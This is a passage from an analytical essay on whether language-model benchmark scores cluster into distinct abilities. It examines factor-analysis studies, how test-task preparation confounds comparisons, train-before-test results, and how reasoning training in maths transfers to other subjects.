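The structure also fitted newer models less well. Factors calculated from 48 earlier models reproduced those models' standardised scores with an average error of 0.10, but the error for the newest models was between 0.32 and 0.42. Leaving the newer models out of the calculation could explain some of the gap, but in another check, the error was also about 0.10 for 20 models that the researchers left out one at a time. Maimon and colleagues conclude that the newer models have improved within the same structure. However, one would also expect larger errors if developers had changed which abilities go together.

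### Testing the expected categories

An exploratory analysis can always produce some factors, so it is more informative to name the groups first and then check whether the scores fit them. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did this with the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They selected the models from 3,862, mainly by removing near-copies. They sorted the tests into four categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities behind the ten-domain scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Their statistical model had a factor for each category and a general factor above them.

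It failed because the calculation gave two of the category factors a negative variance, which is impossible because variance measures how widely values are spread. Averaging the correlations that Ilić and Gignac report helps show what went wrong.

| Category (three tests each) | Average correlation within the category | Average correlation with the other nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.68 |
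| Quantitative knowledge | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Reading and writing | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Specialised knowledge | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The reasoning tests correlate less with one another than with the other tests, which is the opposite of what the cluster account predicts. This is mainly because of HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac counted it as reasoning because it needs common sense. It correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, the ambiguous-word test, which they counted as reading, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, which both consist of mathematics problems. Short tests have lower correlations because luck affects them more, and one of the mathematics tests had only 51 questions. But the other had 1,319 and HellaSwag had 10,042, so luck cannot explain the 0.58.

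Combining the two mathematical reasoning tests with the three tests of quantitative knowledge does not produce a much clearer group. The five tests correlate at 0.64 on average with one another, and also at 0.64 with the remaining seven tests. After correcting for the unreliability of short tests, the averages are 0.75 and 0.71. The lowest of the 66 correlations, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same benchmark, one of which the researchers classed as reasoning and the other as mathematical accomplishment. This low correlation could mean that the distinction is real, but the "reasoning" set correlated better with health knowledge than with HellaSwag.

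Reading and specialised knowledge tests group better in the table, but the two categories are hard to tell apart. Reading tests correlate at 0.93 with knowledge tests and at 0.91 with each other. Two of the three reading tests ask about historical passages and come from MMLU, the benchmark that also supplied all the knowledge questions, so shared format and content may explain much of the correlation between the two categories.

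Ilić and Gignac eventually reached an acceptable fit with a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined, and direct links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores. They added some of these features after seeing the data, and repeated adjustments can often make a model fit, so the fact that their original categories didn't fit is better evidence than the fit of the final model.

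### Mixing weak and strong models

Scores on nearly all these tests rise together, and this still holds for newer benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science, instruction following and other areas. A single factor accounted for 75% of the differences. Its loadings were 0.943 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 0.926 for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and 0.834 for Terminal-Bench, where the model carries out tasks through a command line. If the tests shared only this factor, LiveCodeBench would correlate more strongly with GPQA Diamond (0.87) than with Terminal-Bench (0.77).

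The result could mean that coding is not a separate ability, but it could also come from the range of models in the analysis. If a table includes both weak old models and strong new ones, the strong ones will score higher on almost every test. That difference can hide any smaller patterns in the scores, as an invented example shows.

Suppose scores on two coding tests and a history test all depend on a model's overall strength, and the coding scores also depend on a shared coding ability. In a pool of models of mixed strength, overall strength has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points. The standard deviation is 5 points for coding ability and 5 for the part of the score unique to each coding test. For the part unique to the history test it is about 7, so that all three tests vary equally. The two coding tests then correlate at 0.94 and each correlates with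 history at 0.89, so few researchers would see two abilities in the results. In a pool where overall strength has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same correlations are 0.54 and 0.07, and coding stands out clearly, even though coding ability is just as real and varies just as much in both pools.

Pooling different kinds of models can also create groups of tests. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at the reasoning tests and worse at predicting text. Including both these models and others therefore lowers the correlation between reasoning and prediction scores, even if the two abilities do not interfere with each other inside any one model. Differences in difficulty can have a similar effect. If only the largest models can solve three unrelated puzzles and all the others guess, scores on the three puzzles will rise together.

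Kearns tried to control for model size across 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were once difficult for language models. Before adjusting for size, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but not most of it. Part of the remaining correlation may still reflect general strength, because size is an imperfect measure of strength and two models of the same size can differ greatly in their training.

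Kearns then fitted a model that included size and also rescaled the scores, using

log[(s − g)/(1 − s)]

where s is the score and g is the score that guessing would give. On a test with five options per question, this counts a rise from 90% to 95% as about three times as large as a rise from 60% to 65%. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation took its place. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was only a stand-in for size. That goes further than the results do, because rescaling the scores without any information about size split the factor in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. How much a single factor dominates depends partly on how researchers choose to count points.

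None of the three factors corresponds to reasoning. Evaluating logical expressions falls mainly under the first, along with counting objects and recommending films. Logical deduction and spotting fallacies fall under the second, along with detecting sarcasm. Tracking shuffled objects falls under the third. Kearns interprets the factors as capabilities that emerge at different model sizes, with the third mostly present in the largest models. But each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so the factors may partly just separate easy tests from hard ones. Using them to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis gave smaller errors than an existing method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

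Controlling for size may also remove part of the cluster, because if scale causes abilities to improve together, it is one of the mechanisms that Boyd's theory is about. It makes sense to control for size when asking whether reasoning forms a group of its own, but not when asking whether a good model is good at most things.

The choice of tests limits which abilities an analysis can find, too. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Across the six models with scores on both, they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract puzzles. Six models are far too few to establish a separate visual ability. But an analysis of ten benchmarks that hardly test an ability would not find it, no matter how many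 models it included.

### Comparing the best models

People choosing an AI model usually compare a few of the best, and a general factor is least useful for telling those apart. Suppose two leading models tie on an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale, but when an employer tests both on tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, one averages 60% and the other 75%.

The index could still predict work scores very well in a pool that ran from much weaker models up to these two. But it would predict a tie between the two and miss a difference that matters to the employer. One employer's tasks would be a narrow sample, though, and comparing two models would not show which ability made the difference. The higher-scoring model might be better at planning long projects or checking its results, or its developer might have trained it on more tasks like the employer's. Comparing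 twenty leading models on several kinds of work would be much more useful, because it could show whether models that are better at one kind are also better at another.

### What correlations leave open

The factor studies are fairly good evidence that differences between models do not follow the split the category names suggest, between reasoning and knowledge or comprehension. They are much weaker evidence that no such split exists, because most mixed models of very different strength and used whatever tests were available.

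A better pool of models would still not show what causes a correlation. For example, ten companies might each train one model of the same size. Five might buy practice problems in both deduction and planning, because vendors sell both as reasoning, while the other five buy neither. If practice in each skill adds 20 points to that skill and nothing to the other, deduction and planning scores will correlate strongly across the ten models. A factor analysis that included several tests of each would find a reasoning factor, although nothing inside any of the models connects the two skills. The same scores could also come from a common cause inside the models, or from each skill supporting the other.

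A low correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose all ten companies buy the same practice problems, and every model then scores between 93% and 95% on both tests. The remaining differences are mostly luck, so the correlation will be close to zero even if deduction and planning rely on the same internal process. Factor analysis uses only differences between models, so it cannot detect a process that works equally well in all of them.

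To tell these cases apart, researchers have to experiment on models instead of only comparing finished ones. For example, they can give every model the same practice before testing it, which removes some of the differences in preparation.

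## How much of the grouping comes from preparing for the tests?

Suppose four models take two maths tests and two coding tests. Models A and B have a general ability of 50 and models C and D have 30, which is the score each would get on every test without preparation. Their developers prepared A and C for maths and B and D for coding, which raised each model's scores by 20 points on both tests in that subject.

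| Model | Each maths test | Each coding test | Each maths test after equal practice | Each coding test after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the original scores, the two maths tests correlate perfectly with each other, and so do the two coding tests, but maths and coding are uncorrelated. A factor analysis would therefore show two unrelated abilities. If a researcher then gave every model both kinds of practice, all four tests would correlate perfectly, and the analysis would show only one ability.

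This works only if practice has a ceiling, so that A gains nothing from a second maths course. If every course added another 20 points, A would reach 90 in maths and 70 in coding, and the correlation between the subjects would stay at zero. Even if practice did have a ceiling, A and C might be better at maths for some reason that B and D could not make up for by practising. Equal practice would then close only the coding gap. Maths and coding would correlate at 0.71, but the two tests in each subject would still correlate perfectly, so the groups would remain. If equal practice removes a group of tests, uneven practice probably produced it. If the group remains, it may have a deeper cause, or the models may have needed more practice.

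Practice can also break up a group. If A and C had practised for only one of the two maths tests, the other maths test would correlate at 0.71 with both the practised one and the coding tests, so the two maths tests would not stand out as a group.

### Newer models and older ones

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It means using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks during training, without using its test questions. They do not regard it as cheating. For example, the developers of the Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 models included instructions and answers in the pretraining text, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Choosing pretraining text to match benchmarks, as the Apple researchers did, also counts.

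Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November of that year. They used 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The smallest had 70 million weights and the largest 70 billion. To separate the effect of preparation from the effect of scale, they fitted the equation

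score = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point on that scale where scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark.

The researchers then gave every model the same practice, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap on each benchmark was about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models had gained far more than newer ones, as expected if the newer ones had already had most of the benefit.

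Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked on MMLU whether the practice simply suited older models better. They chose the best training settings for each newer model while leaving the older ones on standard settings, and the gap did not return. They also created a gap deliberately by training copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but that lead also disappeared when both groups got further practice.

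These results do not show what the newer models had become better at. To find out, the researchers changed the format of the questions. MMLU lists four answers, and the model answers with a letter. The science test ARC Challenge and the common-sense test HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice.

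In the cloze format, newer and older models differed by at most about a point on ARC and HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Converting MMLU to the cloze format reduced the newer models' lead from 7 points to about 1. So at a given level of computing power, the newer models were better at picking a letter from a list but did not know noticeably more.

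People usually call MMLU a test of knowledge and HellaSwag a test of common sense. In multiple-choice form, both favour models that have practised multiple choice, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together for that reason alone. A factor analyst might wrongly name the resulting group something like "understanding". Researchers could discover the mistake by switching the format, without retraining any models.

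Practice also lowers the scale at which an ability seems to appear. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining without practice, and at about a twentieth of that after 64,000 practice questions. Kearns interpreted three factors in test scores as capabilities that emerge at different model sizes. If practice can move the starting point this far, some differences between such factors could reflect which tasks the models had practised.

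All this assumes that a short course of practice at the end has much the same effect as practice mixed into months of pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support this assumption with a test in which a small program guessed whether a model was newer or older from only its computing power and score. The program was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models had practised, it was right only about 52% of the time on either benchmark, close to the 50% expected from chance. So practised older models look like newer ones in their scores on these two tests, though they could still differ in other ways.

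### Twenty-four benchmarks after equal practice

Two benchmarks are too few to show how abilities group. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. Before each test, the researchers trained every model on that benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 separately trained versions. They call this procedure train-before-test and describe the result as a measure of a model's potential.

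They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Before practice, τ averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks typically ranked 76% of model pairs the same way. After practice, it averaged 0.76, or 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Showing each model five solved examples just before the test, a weaker kind of practice, raised the average to 0.61.

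Zhang and colleagues also calculated the first principal component, the single weighted total of scores that best captures the differences between models. This component, which is closely related to the general factor, accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before practice and 86% after, so the share left for everything else, including separate abilities, formats and luck, fell from 30% to 14%. Among Qwen models alone, the component's share rose from 74% to 93%.

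The researchers sorted the benchmarks into six categories. For each category, the table shows the average agreement among its own benchmarks and their average agreement with those in the other category it matched best.

| Category | Within category, before practice | Best match elsewhere, before practice | Within category, after practice | Best match elsewhere, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
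| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.52 (maths) | 0.75 | 0.76 (question answering) |
| Common sense | 0.68 | 0.65 (medicine) | 0.76 | 0.81 (question answering) |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.66 (science) | 0.83 | 0.81 (common sense, science, medicine) |
| Science | 0.66 | 0.67 (medicine) | 0.77 | 0.81 (question answering) |
| Maths | 0.55 | 0.64 (common sense) | 0.84 | 0.77 (medicine) |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.67 (science) | 0.80 | 0.81 (question answering) |

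Most of these categories were hard to see in the scores even before practice. Across all six, agreement averaged 0.61 within categories and 0.56 between them. Practice raised these averages to 0.79 and 0.75, so agreement within categories was still only slightly higher.

The original scores showed one clear division, between language understanding and most of the rest. Language-understanding tests, which involve tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, agreed with the science tests at only 0.33 and with question answering at 0.37, while science, medicine and question answering agreed with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. After equal practice, language understanding agreed with science at 0.71 and with question answering at 0.76. Most of the division, which could have been taken as evidence that skill with sentences and factual knowledge are different abilities, seems to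 have come from differences in preparation.

Maths changed in the opposite direction. Before the models had equal practice, the maths tests agreed with each other less than with the common-sense tests, as in the example where A and C practise for only one maths test. Afterwards, the maths tests agreed with each other at 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 between maths and the other categories. Equal practice may have uncovered a real group that uneven practice had hidden. A shared format can't explain this agreement, because MathQA is multiple choice and GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer.

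But MathQA and GSM8K are the only two maths tests, so the 0.84 is a single comparison. MathQA agreed slightly better with CommonsenseQA, a common-sense test (0.85), and GSM8K agreed almost as well with MedMCQA, a medical examination (0.82), though neither pair has an obvious subject in common. The case for a maths group would be much stronger if four or five maths tests all agreed better with one another than with tests of anything else.

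Fine-tuning could have created the general agreement by making all the models alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text before this fine-tuning. The text came from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific abstracts, all from 2025 and so too recent for any of the models to have seen. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed at 0.78 with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning mostly revealed an order that already existed. The agreement was only 0.51 for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, probably because that training improves benchmark scores but makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

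The models' order came mainly from scale. The first component rises with the computing power used in pretraining, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights. Among models with seven to eight billion weights, average agreement was 0.19 before practice and 0.28 after. In every other size group, agreement after practice was between 0.42 and 0.70, higher than before practice but lower than in the full set.

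This is again the problem of mixing weak and strong models, which equal practice does not solve. Luck may explain much of the low agreement among models of similar strength. The practice was also light, since the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it may not have made up for one developer's much heavier use of maths or science text. Or similar-sized models may really have different strengths. The results are good evidence that one general strength explains most differences across a wide range of small models, but poor evidence that models of the same size have no separate abilities.

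The choice of benchmarks also favoured agreement. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with practice. The five included LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. They dropped another benchmark because its ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others before practice, which they blamed on the prompt's odd wording. Most of the remaining tests are multiple choice, and none tests coding, so the data don't cover the coding half of the opening example.

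### Practice without an answer key

Train-before-test needs practice questions, which many reasoning benchmarks don't include. Researchers can borrow questions from elsewhere, but the result then depends on which ones they choose. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on four different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set.

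Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question, which teaches it the kind of response the test requires. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and those that give the most common answer are rewarded as correct. On MATH500, changing the initial question altered the final score by less than one point.

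To check whether practising on the test questions gives models an unfair advantage, even without the answers, Wang and Heckel let several models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well. Majority voting can also go wrong because it rewards agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong. When the researchers skipped the initial question on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses.

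After this practice, the correlation between models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. These are the two tests in Zhang and colleagues' maths category, so their high agreement was probably not specific to one training method. But Wang and Heckel compared rankings only on maths tests, so their result doesn't show whether, after practice, maths tests agree more with one another than with tests of history or common sense.

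The same method also narrowed the gap between base models and versions that developers had trained for mathematical reasoning. Such versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reportedly led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared after practice. A Llama base model scored 0.6% on MATH500, and a version trained for reasoning scored 50.0%. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

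A model that can't do mathematics is unlikely to reach 40% by training on votes among its own answers. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That may be too strong. Their practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is how developers had trained many of the special versions, so the base models could have caught up partly by learning to reason more reliably. For example, voting can make a model apply a usually correct method more consistently. The scores from before practice also came from other researchers' papers, and differences in prompts or settings may account for some of the original gap.

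One type of model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage over the base models after all the models had been briefly trained for the tests. These models had already learned from the responses of a much stronger model. So training can produce differences that brief test preparation does not remove, even within a single category.

The method does not work well for coding. Thirty-two correct answers to an arithmetic problem all contain the same number, but 32 correct programs may all be different, so there is no obvious majority to reward. Researchers could compare what the programs do instead of their text, or reward programs that pass a set of tests, but they would then need the tests.

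### Looking for practice in published scores

Leading AI companies often make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so anyone studying those models has to look for signs of practice in ordinary scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

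score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

If developers train for particular benchmarks, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large AI developers had published a score on it. They estimated each model's capability from nine optimized-for benchmarks and again from ten others, all from 2024 or later. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set. Leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals less than three months of progress.

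To see whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random sets. Between 10% and 37% of these splits gave a difference at least as large, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. They report no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or choose which scores to publish.

This is a useful check on the idea that benchmark scores come mostly from preparation. If leading models owed most of their scores to practice on the benchmarks their developers advertise, the gap could have been as large as several years of progress, but the estimate is far smaller. Still, a small difference in the expected direction, measured on 19 benchmarks, does not show that the true difference is zero. The researchers also excluded systems built specially for one benchmark, such as the many programs that guide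 a model through SWE-bench Verified, because those would have distorted the capability estimates.

A published score is also only a rough sign that a developer trained for the test. A developer can publish a score on a test it never prepared for, or buy training tasks that resemble a test it never mentions. More importantly, the comparison can detect practice only if it helps with one set of benchmarks more than the other. SWE-bench Verified is on the optimized-for list, and GSO-Bench, which involves making software run faster, is on the other. A developer who trained heavily on all kinds of programming would improve on both, and the difference between the lists might not change.

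Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similarly broad benefits from practice at multiple choice, which helped with questions about both science and everyday scenes. The two results are compatible, because leading developers may do little training that helps with only one benchmark and a great deal that helps with a whole format or category.

The scores contain some evidence of this broader specialisation. Ho and colleagues looked at where their single scale predicted scores badly. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

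They also describe Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data. The largest component after general capability was what Burnham called "Claudiness", which is strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. This resembles the opening example, in which some developers practise coding and others practise maths. Among these models, one that is unusually good at coding for its overall strength can be expected to be somewhat worse at maths. It is hard to see why coding itself would interfere with maths, so one company's priorities seem a likelier explanation. Confirming this would require giving Claude and its rivals the same practice.

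### Is practised ability real?

One objection is that people acquire most of their abilities through practice, and a surgeon's skill is real even though it was learned in medical school. Likewise, if A scores 70 in maths because its developer trained it on maths, A is still better at maths than B, and a category that records the difference describes something real.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a related point with the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City at an altitude of 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers did not forbid such training. These runners' advantage was real, but somebody predicting a race at sea level would have been wrong to assume that all of it would carry over.

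The objection is correct for people who use models without training them further. A customer who needs some maths done today should choose A over B, because B's potential is useless to anyone who can't train it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend ordinary testing for decisions about immediate use. They recommend train-before-test for developers choosing a model to adapt, who care more about how well it performs after further training.

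Whether the objection also supports the categories depends on what the practice improved. In the case of MMLU, practice made the newer models better at answering multiple-choice questions, a real ability but a different one from the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Their lead almost vanished when the researchers asked for the same knowledge in the cloze format. A law firm that chose a newer model over an equally large older one because of its MMLU score, expecting it to know more law, would have been disappointed.

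The objection is more convincing for GSM8K. A model trained on six hundred thousand maths problems may well have learned some mathematics, not just the test format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote MMLU in another format but did not do the same for GSM8K, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point lead would have carried over to other mathematical work. The older models' catching up does not settle this, because they could have done so by learning the same mathematics.

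A difference between models can be real even if the weaker model could easily catch up. Most adults can learn to drive within a few months, but there is still a real difference between people who can drive and people who can't. However, a difference that can be removed with little training is less likely to last. If B's developer can add 20 points in maths with a few days of training, the gap between A and B describes the current models fairly well but is a poor guide to next year's. The lead of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models would probably take more work to remove, so it may be a better guide.

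To find out whether practice creates an ability as broad as its category, researchers need to train models on some tests in the category and evaluate them on others. Train-before-test usually doesn't do this, because it trains each model for the test it is about to take. The closest it comes is with MMLU, where the training material consisted of questions from other benchmarks. That material also removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag, so the benefit spread across subjects that share a format. In the Apple researchers' results, text chosen for one benchmark improved scores on some others and lowered them on the rest, which suggests that the spread is uneven and hard to predict from the names of the tests.

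In the opening example, one could give all four models a third maths test that none of the developers knew about. If A scored 70 and B scored 50, A's practice would have made it better at maths in general, and it would be fair to call A "good at maths" even though its developer could have trained it differently. If both scored 50, the practice would only have made A better at the first two tests.

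## Is reasoning one ability?

Developers who want a model to reason better mostly train it on mathematics and code. If reasoning is one ability, the model should also improve at logic puzzles, planning and science questions it never practised. Since 2025, several groups have checked this by training small open models on one subject and testing them on others. The training carries over well in some directions and hardly at all in others, and part of the apparent improvement in reasoning comes only from practice at giving answers in the right format.

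### How the meaning of "reasoning" shifted

In early tests of language models, reasoning usually meant short problems in logic or common sense. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) gives a typical logic problem, in which the model must use a few clues about five coloured books on a shelf to work out which is leftmost. HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, also counted as reasoning, and Ilić and Gignac still classed it that way in 2023.

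Around 2022, researchers found that models did better on many problems if they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. People began to call these written steps "reasoning" as well, which is how *SARL* (2026) uses the word. In this sense, a model can produce pages of reasoning and still get the answer wrong.

In late 2024, "reasoning model" became the name of a type of product, first with OpenAI's o1 and then with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning became central to these systems partly because a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks. A program could not check some other reasoning, such as an explanation of why a friend is upset.

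Research on reasoning has concentrated on tasks whose answers can be checked. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of work on reinforcement learning for reasoning trained and tested models only on maths and code. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) call maths a "popular proxy task" for reasoning. They sort their tests into maths, other reasoning (coding, science, medicine and planning) and "non-reasoning". The last group includes MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, such as whether a holiday lasts longer than a walk.

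This looks like what Hauswald calls category-looping, in which a category changes although its members have not. Huan and colleagues put tasks in the third group because they don't need "extensive" reasoning. That standard suits models that write long chains of steps, and it would have made little sense before such models existed. But the shift is incomplete. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still puts HellaSwag under "comprehensive reasoning", and Bonial and colleagues reserve advanced reasoning for applying knowledge to unfamiliar problems in any subject. The models have changed as well, because developers trained them on what "reasoning" had come to mean.

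### What training on maths improves

Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in maths, the gains did not transfer to other subjects. The models differed in many ways, so the group trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of maths problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and trained others to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

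Reinforcement learning raised the average on four maths tests from 28% to 54%. The average on the four tests of other reasoning rose from 30% to 51%, and on the four "non-reasoning" tests from 46% to 53%. To compare such gains, the group used a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in maths)

The index for other reasoning was 79.6, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over. But the index would be about 15 without one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold, from 10.7% to 65.4%.

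*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model on the same maths problems, and measured its ACPBench score as 54.3% before that training and 66.1% afterwards. The two groups' trained models scored almost the same, so most of the first group's sixfold gain probably came from how that group had tested the untrained model, for example from the answer format it required.

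Cheng, Huang and colleagues also gave the maths problems to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The table shows scores in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
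| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved in coding, science and planning without being trained on them, as one would expect if reasoning were one ability. Gemma got slightly worse at science and planning, but it had gained little in maths, so there was little improvement to carry over.

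Both models gained more on CoQA, which Huan and colleagues class as non-reasoning, than on any other test the group used. A model that understands graduate science questions is unlikely to have misunderstood nearly nine in ten questions about a short passage. CoQA scores an answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer, so the training may mainly have made the models' answers more concise.

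Lower scores can be misleading for the same reason. After imitation training, both models scored 0% on one science test, probably because their answers were in the wrong form. Qwen's score on another science test, GPQA Diamond, rose from 42.4% to 56.1%. Imitation also raised Qwen's AIME score to 63.0%, far above that of the copy trained by reinforcement, but lowered its coding score from 29.4% to 18.8%. Whether training on maths helps or harms coding therefore depends partly on the training method.

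*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) illustrates how much answer format can affect a benchmark score. The untrained model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the required answer template. Training it by imitation to construct counterexamples to mathematical statements raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%. Because the first 42-point gain may partly reflect learning the template, the last ten points are better evidence of mathematical improvement.

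### Training on other subjects

Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested how training on one subject affects performance on others, using six subjects: maths, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from each subject and tested every copy on all six. Maths, code and science scores improved after training on almost any of the subjects. Logic, simulation and table scores improved much only after training on the same subject. The pattern was nearly the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

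In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The table gives percentages at the end of training, with the average at the first training step for comparison.

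| Trained on | Maths (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 40 | 10 | 21 | 2 |
| Maths | 66 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Science | 63 | 37 | 26 | 4 |
| Logic | 61 | 22 | 98 | 6 |
| Puzzles | 58 | 29 | 33 | 29 |

The maths results hardly depended on what the model had practised, while the logic results depended almost entirely on it. The first column alone would suggest that reasoning is one ability, but the third alone would suggest that knights and knaves problems are unrelated to the rest. Even practice on the logic problems and the puzzles, which most people would both call logical reasoning, did little to improve results on the other.

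The rise in the science column from 10% to 20% after maths training may not mean the model got better at science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. To start at 10%, the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and giving more usable answers could explain the entire rise.

Training on one subject can also undo training on another. In a further experiment, a model's science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4% after additional training on maths. When the maths training came first, the final science score was 40.8%. In the first case, the maths training erased nearly half of what the model had gained in science, which suggests that the two abilities do not simply support each other.

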